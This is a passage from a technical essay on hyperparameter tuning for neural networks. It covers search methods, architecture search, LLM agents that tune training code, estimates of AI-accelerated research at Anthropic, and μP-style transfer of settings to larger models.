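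Ordinary training on text is less sensitive to the learning rate. In *Depth Memory* (2026), a standard network with 1.5 billion weights reached a loss of 2.2554 at a rate of 0.0005, 2.2496 at 0.001 and 2.2633 at 0.002, so a fourfold range of rates changed the loss by only 0.6%. That difference is too small to matter to someone using the network, but it can mislead someone comparing two networks. The paper's new design reached 2.2141, which is 0.0355 better than the standard network at its best. If the standard network had been run only at 0.002, the improvement would have been overstated by almost 40%.

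### Settings that depend on each other

AdamW, a variant of Adam that has become the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts each weight's slope for the size of its recent slopes and applies weight decay λ separately:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × (adjusted slope)

The decay is the product ηλ, so an engineer who doubles the learning rate η also doubles the decay unless she halves λ. Stronger weight decay in turn raises the best learning rate when a network makes several passes over the same text, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

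The best settings also depend on batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the slope, so a bigger step often works better. In *Seesaw* (2025), a language model with 150 million weights did best with η = 0.003 and λ = 0.0001 at batch sizes of 128 and 256, but with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 at 512. The search covered only four learning rates, so the true optimum may have moved less than these figures suggest. Still, doubling the batch from 256 and keeping the old settings would have meant using less than a third of the best learning rate found and a tenth of the best weight decay.

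Hyperparameters are hard to choose partly because the published formulas for setting them disagree. *Power Lines* (2025) cites some reports that the best learning rate grows in proportion to batch size, others that it grows with the square root of batch size, and more recent findings that it falls once the batch passes a critical size. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) notes contradictory results on how the best learning rate changes with the amount of data.

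Architecture can interact with the optimiser even more strongly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained simulated robots with several algorithms, varying one setting at a time. On a hopping robot, an algorithm called PPO earned an average reward of 2,790 when the network choosing the actions had two middle layers of 64 neurons each, but only 61 when those layers had 400 and 300 neurons. By a standard measure, each update changed the larger network's behaviour about 33 times as much as the smaller one's, so the larger network probably needed a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on each update. A related algorithm, TRPO, did slightly better with the larger network. Henderson and colleagues blame this "intricate interplay of hyperparameters" for much of the difficulty of reproducing results in their field.

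Some evidence from the time of the LessWrong exchange suggests that hyperparameters do not always interact strongly. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, trained variants of the long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network from the 1990s, on speech, handwriting and music. After 5,400 runs, they found that the hyperparameters they varied were "virtually independent". An engineer working on those recurrent networks could therefore tune one setting at a time.

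### The number of combinations

With six settings and five values for each, trying every combination takes 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. Adding a seventh setting raises the total to 78,125. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) considered such a grid for an LSTM in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, but they swapped the five and the six and so put it at nearly 8,000 runs. The longest job in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, a small network learning to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, took about five and a half hours on one graphics card. At that speed, the six-setting grid would take almost ten years on one card. Melis and colleagues instead used an automatic tuner that needed about 1,500 runs.

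Changing one setting at a time takes only 30 runs per round. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, repeating the rounds until no single change helped much. But when settings interact, this kind of search can stop at a combination that would improve only if two settings changed at once. Even 30 runs are too many when one run occupies thousands of processors for weeks.

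### Luck

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random starting weights and the order of its examples. Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that someone using a standard statistical test would have concluded they came from different methods (p = 0.0016). One split of ten runs doesn't show how often this happens, but researchers in the field were then publishing averages of five runs or fewer.

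Supervised training is steadier, but chance can still hide the effect of a setting. Melis and colleagues measured their language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Retraining with the same settings changed the perplexity by about 0.4. Their one-layer and two-layer LSTMs scored 59.5 and 59.6, so two runs of the same network could easily differ by more than these two networks did. Repeating a run with the same seed caused almost as much variation as changing the seed, because the graphics card did not always add numbers in the same order.

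Luck also distorts the search. The best of a thousand runs is likely to have had both a good setting and good luck. When Melis and colleagues retrained their winners, the average score was about one standard deviation worse than the original winning score, which is a modest error for such a long search.

### How much expertise tuning takes

Open Philanthropy's 2015 notes, in discussing Dario Amodei's work on speech recognition, describe changes such as adding layers, altering the loss, or choosing the order of training examples as "more of an art than a science." Starting with easy examples often worked better, but researchers had little theory to explain why. Chris Olah added that deep learning papers often left out training details needed to repeat the work. Newcomers therefore could not simply look up good settings, which supports the word "scarce" in P2. However, the notes are testimony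 from researchers who were trying to set records, where small gains count most.

Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, tested the claim by giving 31 people the same image classifier, the same ten categories of photographs and 120 minutes to find the best settings. Participants had to choose four hyperparameters, such as the batch size and the optimiser, and could change eleven others from their default values. They could watch the loss during training and stop unpromising runs. Between them they tried 463 combinations. The settings mattered, since accuracy across 320 random combinations averaged 41.8% with a standard deviation of 24.3 points.

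Participants' experience and final accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean that more experienced people always did better. Experienced participants also needed fewer tries. Even among the experts, results differed by as much as five points, which is more than the improvement many papers claim for a new method.

That supports P2, but "expert" here meant someone with more than nine months of deep learning experience. Most of the experienced participants started with the defaults and built on them, while novices changed the optional settings immediately, often by guessing. Everyone who started from the defaults ended above 50%. Part of the experts' advantage may therefore have been knowing which settings to leave at their defaults, which a beginner can learn quickly. The study can't separate this from other differences between the groups, and it covered only one small network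 and one image dataset.

### What retuning did to published results

When tuning is difficult, researchers can mistake a better-tuned network for a better design. Melis and colleagues showed that this had happened with language models. They retuned the LSTM and two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS (which a search program had found). The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

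| Design | Earlier published result | Retuned, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The old design, the LSTM, went from last place to first. Some of its gain came from additions such as extra connections between layers, which Melis and colleagues also made to the other designs where applicable. They suspect that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached 57.3 with a plain LSTM.

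Optimisers have a similar history. Several papers claimed that new ones trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared ten of them with AdamW, tuning each separately, on models with up to 1.2 billion weights. They found that many papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and that tuning this one number could double AdamW's speed on a small model. None of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. Giving every optimiser the same settings would also have been unfair, because Lion, one of the ten, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

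Studies that tune hyperparameters carefully can still rank optimisers differently. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reaches a different ranking from Wen and colleagues, who attribute the difference mainly to batch size and to how each team tuned its learning rates.

This is still a problem. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) re-examined a change to the optimiser Muon that weakens weight decay towards the end of training. When both versions used the same settings, the change saved as much computation as a 1.52-fold speed-up. After each version was tuned, the saving was equivalent to a 1.03-fold speed-up. The shared weight decay had been too strong for both versions, and the new one happened to apply about a quarter less of it in total. The models were tiny, with at most 15 million weights in use at a time, and the share of the advantage that remained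 after tuning rose from about 10% to 21% as model size increased.

In these episodes, specialists with every reason to be careful chose poor settings for the methods they were trying to beat. But poor settings can come from lack of effort as well as lack of skill. Melis and colleagues corrected the earlier results mostly by using computing time, and a program picked the values. This suggests that tuning requires less rare skill than it seemed to, although people still decided which settings the program should vary.

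### The case for leaving settings alone

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether tuning is worth the effort by trying fifteen optimisers on eight problems, including classifying small pictures and predicting text. They allowed each optimiser 1, 25, 50 or 75 attempts to find good settings. With four ways of changing the learning rate during training, this made 53,760 runs. Fifty attempts improved the median result by about 3.4% over the default settings. Trying several optimisers with their defaults and keeping the best did about as well as tuning one. The differences between optimisers were similar to those between repeated runs of a single optimiser.

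Wen and colleagues found that many hyperparameters could be moved away from their best values with little effect. For the Muon optimizer, the learning rate was the only hyperparameter that both mattered and needed adjusting as the model or its training data grew. Melis and colleagues also found broad regions of good settings. Most combinations of values from the best 15–25% of each hyperparameter's range came within 3 points of the best perplexity.

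This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary user needs an expert, but for each problem Schmidt and colleagues fixed the architecture, batch size and main regularisation setting, which someone had already chosen. They also left out transformers and reinforcement learning, and warn that their advice may not carry over. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum did badly at their default settings, and VGG and Deep Speech 2 both used momentum. The objection is therefore stronger today, when Adam and its relatives are standard, than it was for the record-setting networks of 2015.

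### Whether each task needs its own settings

Melis and colleagues took the settings that suited a small LSTM on the Penn Treebank and used them on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both tasks involve predicting the next word of English text. The reused settings gave a perplexity of 83.2, while new ones gave a record 69.1, a very large gap for such similar tasks. Even so, 83.2 was better than most earlier networks had managed, including one twice the size, for which an earlier team had published 87.7.

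Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, looked for one set of optimiser and regularisation settings that would work for eight tasks, from transcribing speech to predicting clicks on advertisements. They first tried ten versions of methods that are supposed to make the learning rate unnecessary. With their published defaults, one of the ten reached one of the eight accuracy targets, and the other nine reached none. A single setting of AdamW, which they found by trying hundreds of candidates on all eight tasks, reached four targets, including those for a Vision Transformer for photographs and two speech recognisers, a Conformer and a version of Deep Speech. It missed the target for ResNet-50, with an error rate of 25.2% against a target of 22.6%.

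One learning rate and one weight decay can therefore work competitively for both photographs and speech, which someone who took P2 literally would not expect. The test was somewhat generous, because each task kept its own architecture, batch size and training length, and Kasimbeg and colleagues chose the setting on the same tasks they used to judge it. They still call tuning "crucial (and expensive)".

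P2 was mostly right that the best networks of 2015 needed new settings for each task and that experience helped in choosing them. "Scarce human skill" was an exaggeration, at least for anyone who wanted a good network rather than a record-setting one. Nine months of practice gave people much of the skill they needed, and computing time could replace much of the rest.

Hyperparameters are still hard to choose mainly for new methods, for unstable kinds of training such as reinforcement learning, and for models too large to train twice. Engineers increasingly use formulas or programs to choose the values. *Universal scaling law* (2026) describes how scaling rules set the learning rate and weight decay for MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion weights, and in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) a language model proposes the settings. Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that someone must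 still decide which settings a search program varies and over what range, and that these decisions usually come from "the mysterious well of expert intuition".

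## Automating the search for settings and architectures

If programs can choose hyperparameters as well as specialists do, computing time can replace the scarce skill in P2. How well the programs do depends on how they choose which settings to try next and how much a specialist has to decide before the search starts.

### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Suppose the learning rate matters a great deal and a second setting hardly matters. A grid of nine runs tests only three learning rates, each with three values of the second setting, while nine runs that draw both settings at random test nine learning rates.

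Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that this situation is common. An earlier study had tuned small networks on eight image datasets, such as rotated digits, using grids that averaged 100 runs. Bergstra and Bengio drew seven hyperparameters at random from roughly the same ranges, and the best of eight random runs matched or beat the grid. They then measured how strongly each setting affected accuracy and found that between one and four of the seven mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate always did, but the others varied. The penalty on large weights mattered for some datasets and the number of neurons for others, so no single grid could have been efficient for all eight.

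Random search also has a simple guarantee. A random run has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of the space, so the chance that at least one of T runs lands there is

1 − 0.95^T

which for 60 runs is 1 − 0.046, or about 95%. The number of settings does not appear in the formula.

However, the guarantee covers only the best 5% of the ranges someone chose, and even the best 5% may be poor. If one combination in a thousand works, 60 random runs have only a 6% chance of finding one. Widening the search can also make it harder. When Bergstra and Bengio added two settings for preprocessing the pictures, random search needed 32 runs instead of 8 to beat the grid consistently, because many kinds of preprocessing made the results worse. But with 64 runs or more, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space.

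They also tried a harder case, deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time before the final training. These had 32 settings, which specialists had already tuned by combining grids with their own judgement. Three years before the LessWrong exchange, random search matched the specialists' results on four of seven datasets and improved on them on one. But in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), Bergstra and other colleagues had found that random search was unreliable for these networks, and that programs that learned from earlier runs found significantly better settings on the hardest datasets.

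### Bayesian optimisation

Random search doesn't use the results of earlier runs, so it will try a high learning rate again even if the last ten high rates failed. Bayesian optimisation begins with a few runs and fits a statistical model to their results. The model predicts the validation error of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is usually low near settings already tried and high far from them. A formula uses the predicted error and its uncertainty to pick the next run. The program then updates the model with the new result and repeats the process.

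A common formula is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new run would beat the best error so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best error so far is 10%. The model predicts an error of 9.5% for setting A, with no uncertainty, and an equal chance of 8% or 13% for setting B.

| Setting | Average predicted error | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
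| B | 10.5% | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 point |

The program tries B, although B is worse on average, because a bad result wastes only one run and a good one becomes the new best result. Melis and colleagues used this kind of tuner to retune their language models.

Bayesian optimisation is most useful when each run takes a lot of computation. It is harder to spread over many processors than random search, because each choice depends on earlier results. With dozens of settings, its model may need many runs before it predicts well, and a lucky run can skew its predictions. *Design Patterns for Resource-Constrained Automated Deep-Learning Methods* (Tuggener, Amirian and colleagues, 2020) reported that there was still no large difference in performance between random search and more sophisticated methods.

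### Stopping bad runs early

Grid search, random search and plain Bayesian optimisation train every candidate fully, even those with no chance of doing well. Successive halving trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst, and trains the rest for longer. It can keep any fixed share of candidates each round, not only half. The table shows a version that starts with 81 settings and keeps a third after each round.

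| Round | Settings | Units of training for each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, compared with 81 × 81 = 6,561 for training all the settings fully. If survivors continue from where they stopped instead of starting again, the total falls to 297.

Successive halving fails when early results are a poor guide to final ones. A low learning rate often makes slow progress at first but ends with a better network, and successive halving may discard it in the first round. Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues published in 2017, protects against this by repeating the procedure with different numbers of settings and amounts of initial training. If the maximum is 81 units of training per setting, there are five repetitions. One starts with 81 settings and one unit of training each,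 others start with fewer settings and more training, and the last trains five settings fully without dropping any. The repetitions use similar amounts of computation, so Hyperband uses about five times as much as the best of them would alone. Hyperband still draws its settings at random, while a later method, BOHB, uses a Bayesian model to choose them.

### Searching for architectures

Programs can also choose the layers. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used a neural network, the controller, to design image networks. The controller picks a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters for each layer in turn. A program then builds the network, trains it and measures its validation accuracy. This accuracy is the controller's reward, and training the controller makes the choices that led to high accuracy more likely.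 Gradient descent can adjust the probabilities of these choices because they change smoothly, unlike the number of layers.

The search trained 12,800 networks on the small images in CIFAR-10, using 800 GPUs at a time. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, about the same as the best human-designed networks. The same method produced NAS, the language-model architecture that performed worse than the LSTM when Melis and colleagues retuned both.

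In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar then asked whether the controller helped much. They drew architectures at random and stopped training poor ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method that needed far less computation than the original controller. They also tried random search with weight sharing, in which all candidates take their weights from one large network so that the program need not train each from scratch. This gave the best result of any architecture search up to then on the Penn Treebank, and a highly competitive one on CIFAR-10. Tuggener and colleagues found the literature inconclusive on whether controllers and evolutionary methods consistently beat random search.

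If random designs from a space do nearly as well as carefully selected ones, much of their performance comes from how people defined the space. Zoph and Le's controller could choose among four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, which makes 64 possible layers, all of them convolutions. Fifteen such layers can be combined in 64¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁷ ways, and none of these networks is a transformer. Many later programs search only for a small block of layers, which they then stack. This is much faster, but Tuggener and colleagues point out that a space based on prior knowledge may exclude the best architecture if it looks very different from human designs.

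At the other extreme, Google's AutoML-Zero (2020) searched for whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small two-layer networks and a way to train them by gradient descent, but found nothing close to the best image networks of the time. Because the search space contained so little human knowledge, the method had to use its computation to rediscover decades-old ideas.

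### The AutoDL challenge of 2019

*Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (Liu, Pavao and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that tested whether one program could handle new tasks in five modalities with no human help. Every task was to assign labels to images, videos, sound, text or tables, which the organisers had put into a common numerical format. Teams could practise on public datasets and received scores on five hidden ones. They had only one attempt at the final test, which ran their code on ten new datasets, two for each modality. The code had 20 minutes and one graphics card for each dataset, and its score depended on both its final accuracy and how quickly it became accurate.

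The top nine teams, including the winner, DeepWisdom, all used deep learning and wrote separate code for each modality, with explicit rules of the form "if the data are images, do this".

| Modality | DeepWisdom's preparation |
|---|---|
| Images | Two ResNets with weights from ImageNet, and a set of picture alterations from an earlier search |
| Video | A convolutional network with weights from a collection of human actions, and rules for taking 3, 10 or 12 frames |
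| Sound | A simple statistical classifier for the first predictions, then a ResNet with weights from recordings of speakers |
| Text | Rules for cleaning up e-mails and splitting text into words, and a choice of several small networks and a simpler classifier |
| Tables | Three programs that build decision trees, and a neural network without pre-trained weights |

Other teams made similar preparations. The runner-up, DeepBlueAI, kept one in six video frames, converted sound into spectrograms, and removed rare words from text. No team could search for a new architecture in twenty minutes.

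When DeepWisdom removed its pre-trained weights and prepared settings, its scores dropped sharply. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning hyperparameters during the 20 minutes did not help, and that extending the limit to two hours rarely changed the final accuracy. The useful tuning was done beforehand. A team from Freiburg, for example, used BOHB to run 300 five-minute trials on eight practice datasets. Its program then compared each new dataset with those eight and picked the settings most likely to suit it. On the four image and video datasets in the final test, the program did as well as DeepWisdom's entry.

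The winning code handled ten datasets its designers had never seen, so they did not need to apply their skill afresh to each task, as P2 requires, though they did need to write separate code for each modality. Liu and colleagues expected the entries to fail on unfamiliar kinds of data, such as readings from other sensors, and planned to disguise the data in a later contest so that nobody could recognise the modality. Separate code was needed partly because the contest took place before the Vision Transformer and the shared encoders that followed it.

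### Agents that edit the training code

A search program can only change the settings someone has listed, but an agent based on a language model can read the training code, decide what to change, run an experiment and use the result to plan the next one. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simple version of this called autoresearch. An agent receives about 630 lines of code that train a small language model. It edits the code, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the model improved, and repeats, overnight if necessary. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a short guide to the project, the user need not touch the code and mainly contributes a text file that describes the research strategy.

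In one run, reproduced on the website Garry's List, the agent carried out 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. It halved the batch size, added a short, gradual rise in the learning rate at the start, lengthened the decline at the end, added a layer, and restricted most of the attention to nearby tokens. A specialist might have tried any of these. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents offer little beyond older tuning programs if they only adjust numbers within a fixed architecture, and most of the changes in this run were of that kind.

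*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with older search programs on Karpathy's task. Three of the five researchers had been on the Freiburg team in the AutoDL challenge. The researchers gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one graphics card and repeated every search three times. Most methods could change only 14 hyperparameters that a program had extracted from the code, within ranges the researchers set by hand. One agent could edit the code freely.

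The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model uses to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting settings scored about 0.991. Runs that required more than 80 gigabytes of memory failed. The table leaves out some of the methods and language models.

| Method | Language model | Best score, average of three searches | Runs out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
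| Centaur (hybrid) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur (hybrid) | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE (Bayesian optimisation) | None | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary search) | None | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9904 | 1% |

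TPE did better than the code-editing agents, but its lead over the one that used Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.0002. Repeated searches by the same method typically differed by about ten times as much, so the two are effectively tied. The agents also had an advantage because the comparison didn't count the time their language models took to run. However, newer models may do better than Opus 4.6, which was a leading model in early 2026.

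The agent limited to 14 settings made small changes in a narrow region and hardly improved on the starting point. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict the results of untried settings, ran out of memory in 48% or 61% of its runs, depending on the version, even though the language model had a full record of the earlier failures. Random search, which keeps no record, ran out of memory about as often. Smaller models also struggled to write working code. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 87% to 94% of the code edits were invalid.

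Centaur combines an agent with CMA-ES, which keeps track of the most promising combination of settings, how far to move from it, and which settings to change together. On 30% of the runs, Centaur shows this information to a language model, which can replace the suggested settings with its own and nearly always does. CMA-ES then learns from the result, regardless of which of them chose the settings. Centaur averaged 0.9766 even with a language model of only 0.8 billion weights. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models supply knowledge of how transformers train, while CMA-ES keeps better track of what has happened so far. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) develops a similar idea, an agent that can consult a statistical model of past results before each decision.

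All the gains were small. The best method lowered the score by 1.7%, and random search lowered it by 0.4%. Karpathy had started from a good design, so these searches are evidence of how well programs can refine a specialist's work, but much weaker evidence of how well they would do without it.

### Research inside Anthropic

Public experiments with small models may understate what AI companies can do with their own systems. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models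 on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

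Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing makes it twice as fast. Once he allows for the growth in computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

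The amount of code written is a different kind of evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to its projects as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents had more than doubled the average researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.

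None of these estimates separates tuning from the rest of research, so they are only indirect evidence about P2. They suggest that AI has taken over part of the experts' work at Anthropic, one leading company. But Anthropic still has human researchers, and they could still be essential even with a doubling of speed.

### What specialists still have to supply

For small networks and familiar kinds of data, tuning no longer requires scarce skill. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, a day of TPE on one graphics card improved on a well-known specialist's starting settings, and a beginner can run TPE. Someone still had to choose a measure of success, a starting design and sensible ranges, but the AutoDL winners showed that one good set of choices can serve many tasks.

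Automated search is still impractical when a single run takes weeks. Companies therefore use formulas to predict the settings for their largest models from experiments on small ones. They still employ specialists because mistakes at that scale are expensive.

Specialists also remain useful for inventing new kinds of architecture, because most search programs only recombine parts that people have already thought of. A code-editing agent isn't limited to a fixed list of parts. With Opus 4.6, which is itself a trained neural network, the agent matched TPE without anyone choosing its settings or ranges. That weakens both P2 and P4, because a network can learn at least some of the experts' tuning skill.

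## Carrying settings over to larger models and new tasks

Hyperparameter transfer means using small models to predict the settings for a larger one, as some companies do for their largest models, or reusing one task's settings on another. The more widely settings transfer, the less often anyone needs the skill that P2 describes.

Copying a small model's settings to a larger one often fails. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and varied their width, the number of neurons in each middle layer. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold, and the rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest. When they copied the settings of a small translation model to one four times as wide, training diverged.

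### Why width changes the best learning rate

Yang and colleagues explain the problem with a very simple network. It has one input x, one output, n middle neurons and no nonlinear function. If u₁ to uₙ are the weights leading in and v₁ to vₙ the weights leading out, then

output = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) × x

Engineers usually start with random u's of size about 1 and random v's of size about 1/√n. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum has size about 1 at any width.

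A training step adds ηθuᵢ to each vᵢ and ηθvᵢ to each uᵢ, where η is the learning rate and θ depends on the training example. Apart from a term that does not grow with n, the sum changes by

ηθ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + ηθ(v₁² + … + vₙ²) ≈ ηθn + ηθ

Squares are never negative, so they can't cancel. Changing the outgoing weights moves the sum by 256ηθ in a network 256 neurons wide and by 4,096ηθ in one 4,096 wide, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network is 16 times too high for the wide one. Dividing η by 16 would fix that, but it would also shrink the effect of changing the incoming weights, which was only ηθ to begin with. The incoming weights would therefore learn less as the network got wider.

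Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, solves this by giving each layer its own scale. In this network, the v's start at a size of 1/n, and the learning rate becomes η/n for the v's and ηn for the u's. The sum then changes by

(η/n)θ × n + (ηn)θ × n × (1/n²) = ηθ + ηθ

The two layers now contribute equally, and the width n has dropped out.

The rules are slightly different for a transformer trained with Adam, because Adam makes the step for each weight about the same size regardless of that weight's slope. If the width grows by a factor of m, μP changes the weights as follows.

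| Weights | Size at the start | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Table that turns tokens into numbers | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Middle layers | Divided by √m | Divided by m |
| Output layer | Divided by m | Divided by m |

When a model is made m times wider, the usual practice keeps every learning rate the same and divides the output layer's initial weights by only √m. μP also divides the dot product of each query and key by d, the number of entries in each, instead of √d. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so their dot products grow with √d, but training aligns them, and the dot products then grow with d.

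With these rules, a given η changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. As a network gets wider, its behaviour approaches a limit, so two networks close to that limit should have nearly the same best settings. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate that was best at a width of 128 was also best at 8,192. The small network must be wide enough that its best learning rate has settled, but its loss must still be far from the limit, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues found such widths in their experiments but could not explain why they exist.

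### The test on a GPT-3-sized model

Yang and colleagues also tried μP on a language model the size of the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. They reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and ran a random search on this small model. The search took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

The large model, trained with the settings from the search, reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with OpenAI's original settings. Across a range of tests, it did about as well as the 13-billion-weight GPT-3. On LAMBADA, a test of language understanding, it answered 73.5% correctly without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 70.8% for the retrained model and 72.5% for the 13-billion-weight GPT-3. But with several worked examples, it scored below both.

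The retrained model was a flawed baseline. By mistake, it handled token positions differently from the model with the new settings. It also used 16-bit numbers, while the other model used 32-bit numbers because its training kept diverging. Some of the gain may therefore come from these differences rather than the settings. The test is better evidence that a large model can be tuned with little compute than of how much tuning improves the result.

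μP does not cover every setting. Yang and colleagues exclude dropout and weight decay, because the right amount of regularisation depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. They also warn that settings may not carry over to different data or tasks.

### Depth, training length and weight decay

Large models usually have more layers than small ones, and they train on more data in larger batches. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extended μP to all of these differences. A transformer adds each layer's result to that layer's input. If the network becomes L times as deep, they divide each result by L^α before adding it, with α between ½ and 1, so that the additions don't pile up. For batch size and data, their rule is

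new learning rate = old learning rate × √(batch ratio ÷ data ratio)

and weight decay changes by the same factor. With four times as much data and the same batch size, both settings halve. If the batch also grows fourfold, both stay the same.

The Apple team tuned a model with 50 million weights on 1.6 billion tokens, then used the same settings, without further tuning, for a run with about 600 times as much computation. They also gave each of 13 kinds of component, such as attention tables and output weights, its own learning rate and other settings. With the best shared settings, the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to do as well as it did with separate ones. After transfer, the separate settings still made the large model's training 1.32 times as fast. Transfer makes it practical to use far more hyperparameters than anyone could tune on a large model, whereas Cannell had a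 small set in mind.

Other papers adjust the learning rate for depth. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result that the learning rate should scale as depth^(−3/2), which means dividing it by nearly three each time the number of layers doubles. The paper then derives a single depth rule for plain convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers.

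μP may also work for a different reason than its inventors thought. Its derivation assumes that each update to a layer lines up with the layer's inputs, while the weights themselves do not. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this in language models with up to a billion weights and found that it holds only briefly at the start of training. From then on, weight decay does most of the work. Updates enlarge the weights and decay shrinks them, and once the two balance, the size of each update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay.

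When μP divides the learning rate η by m, an engineer has to multiply the weight decay λ by m to keep relative updates equal across widths. If λ stays the same, the best learning rate no longer transfers well in longer runs. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP acts mainly as a warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start, and that a stronger ordinary warm-up can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that transfer with μP works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust weight decay.

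Learning rate and weight decay can offset each other. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, one run of a 164-million-weight model had eight times the learning rate of another but an eighth of the weight decay, so their loss curves were nearly identical late in training. This pattern took many steps to appear. With batches 16 times as large and the same amount of data, training took a sixteenth as many steps, and the learning rate alone still determined the curves.

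Companies use transfer despite these disputes about why it works. Kosson and colleagues list several open language models trained with variants of μP and note that Meta used an in-house technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

### Step Law

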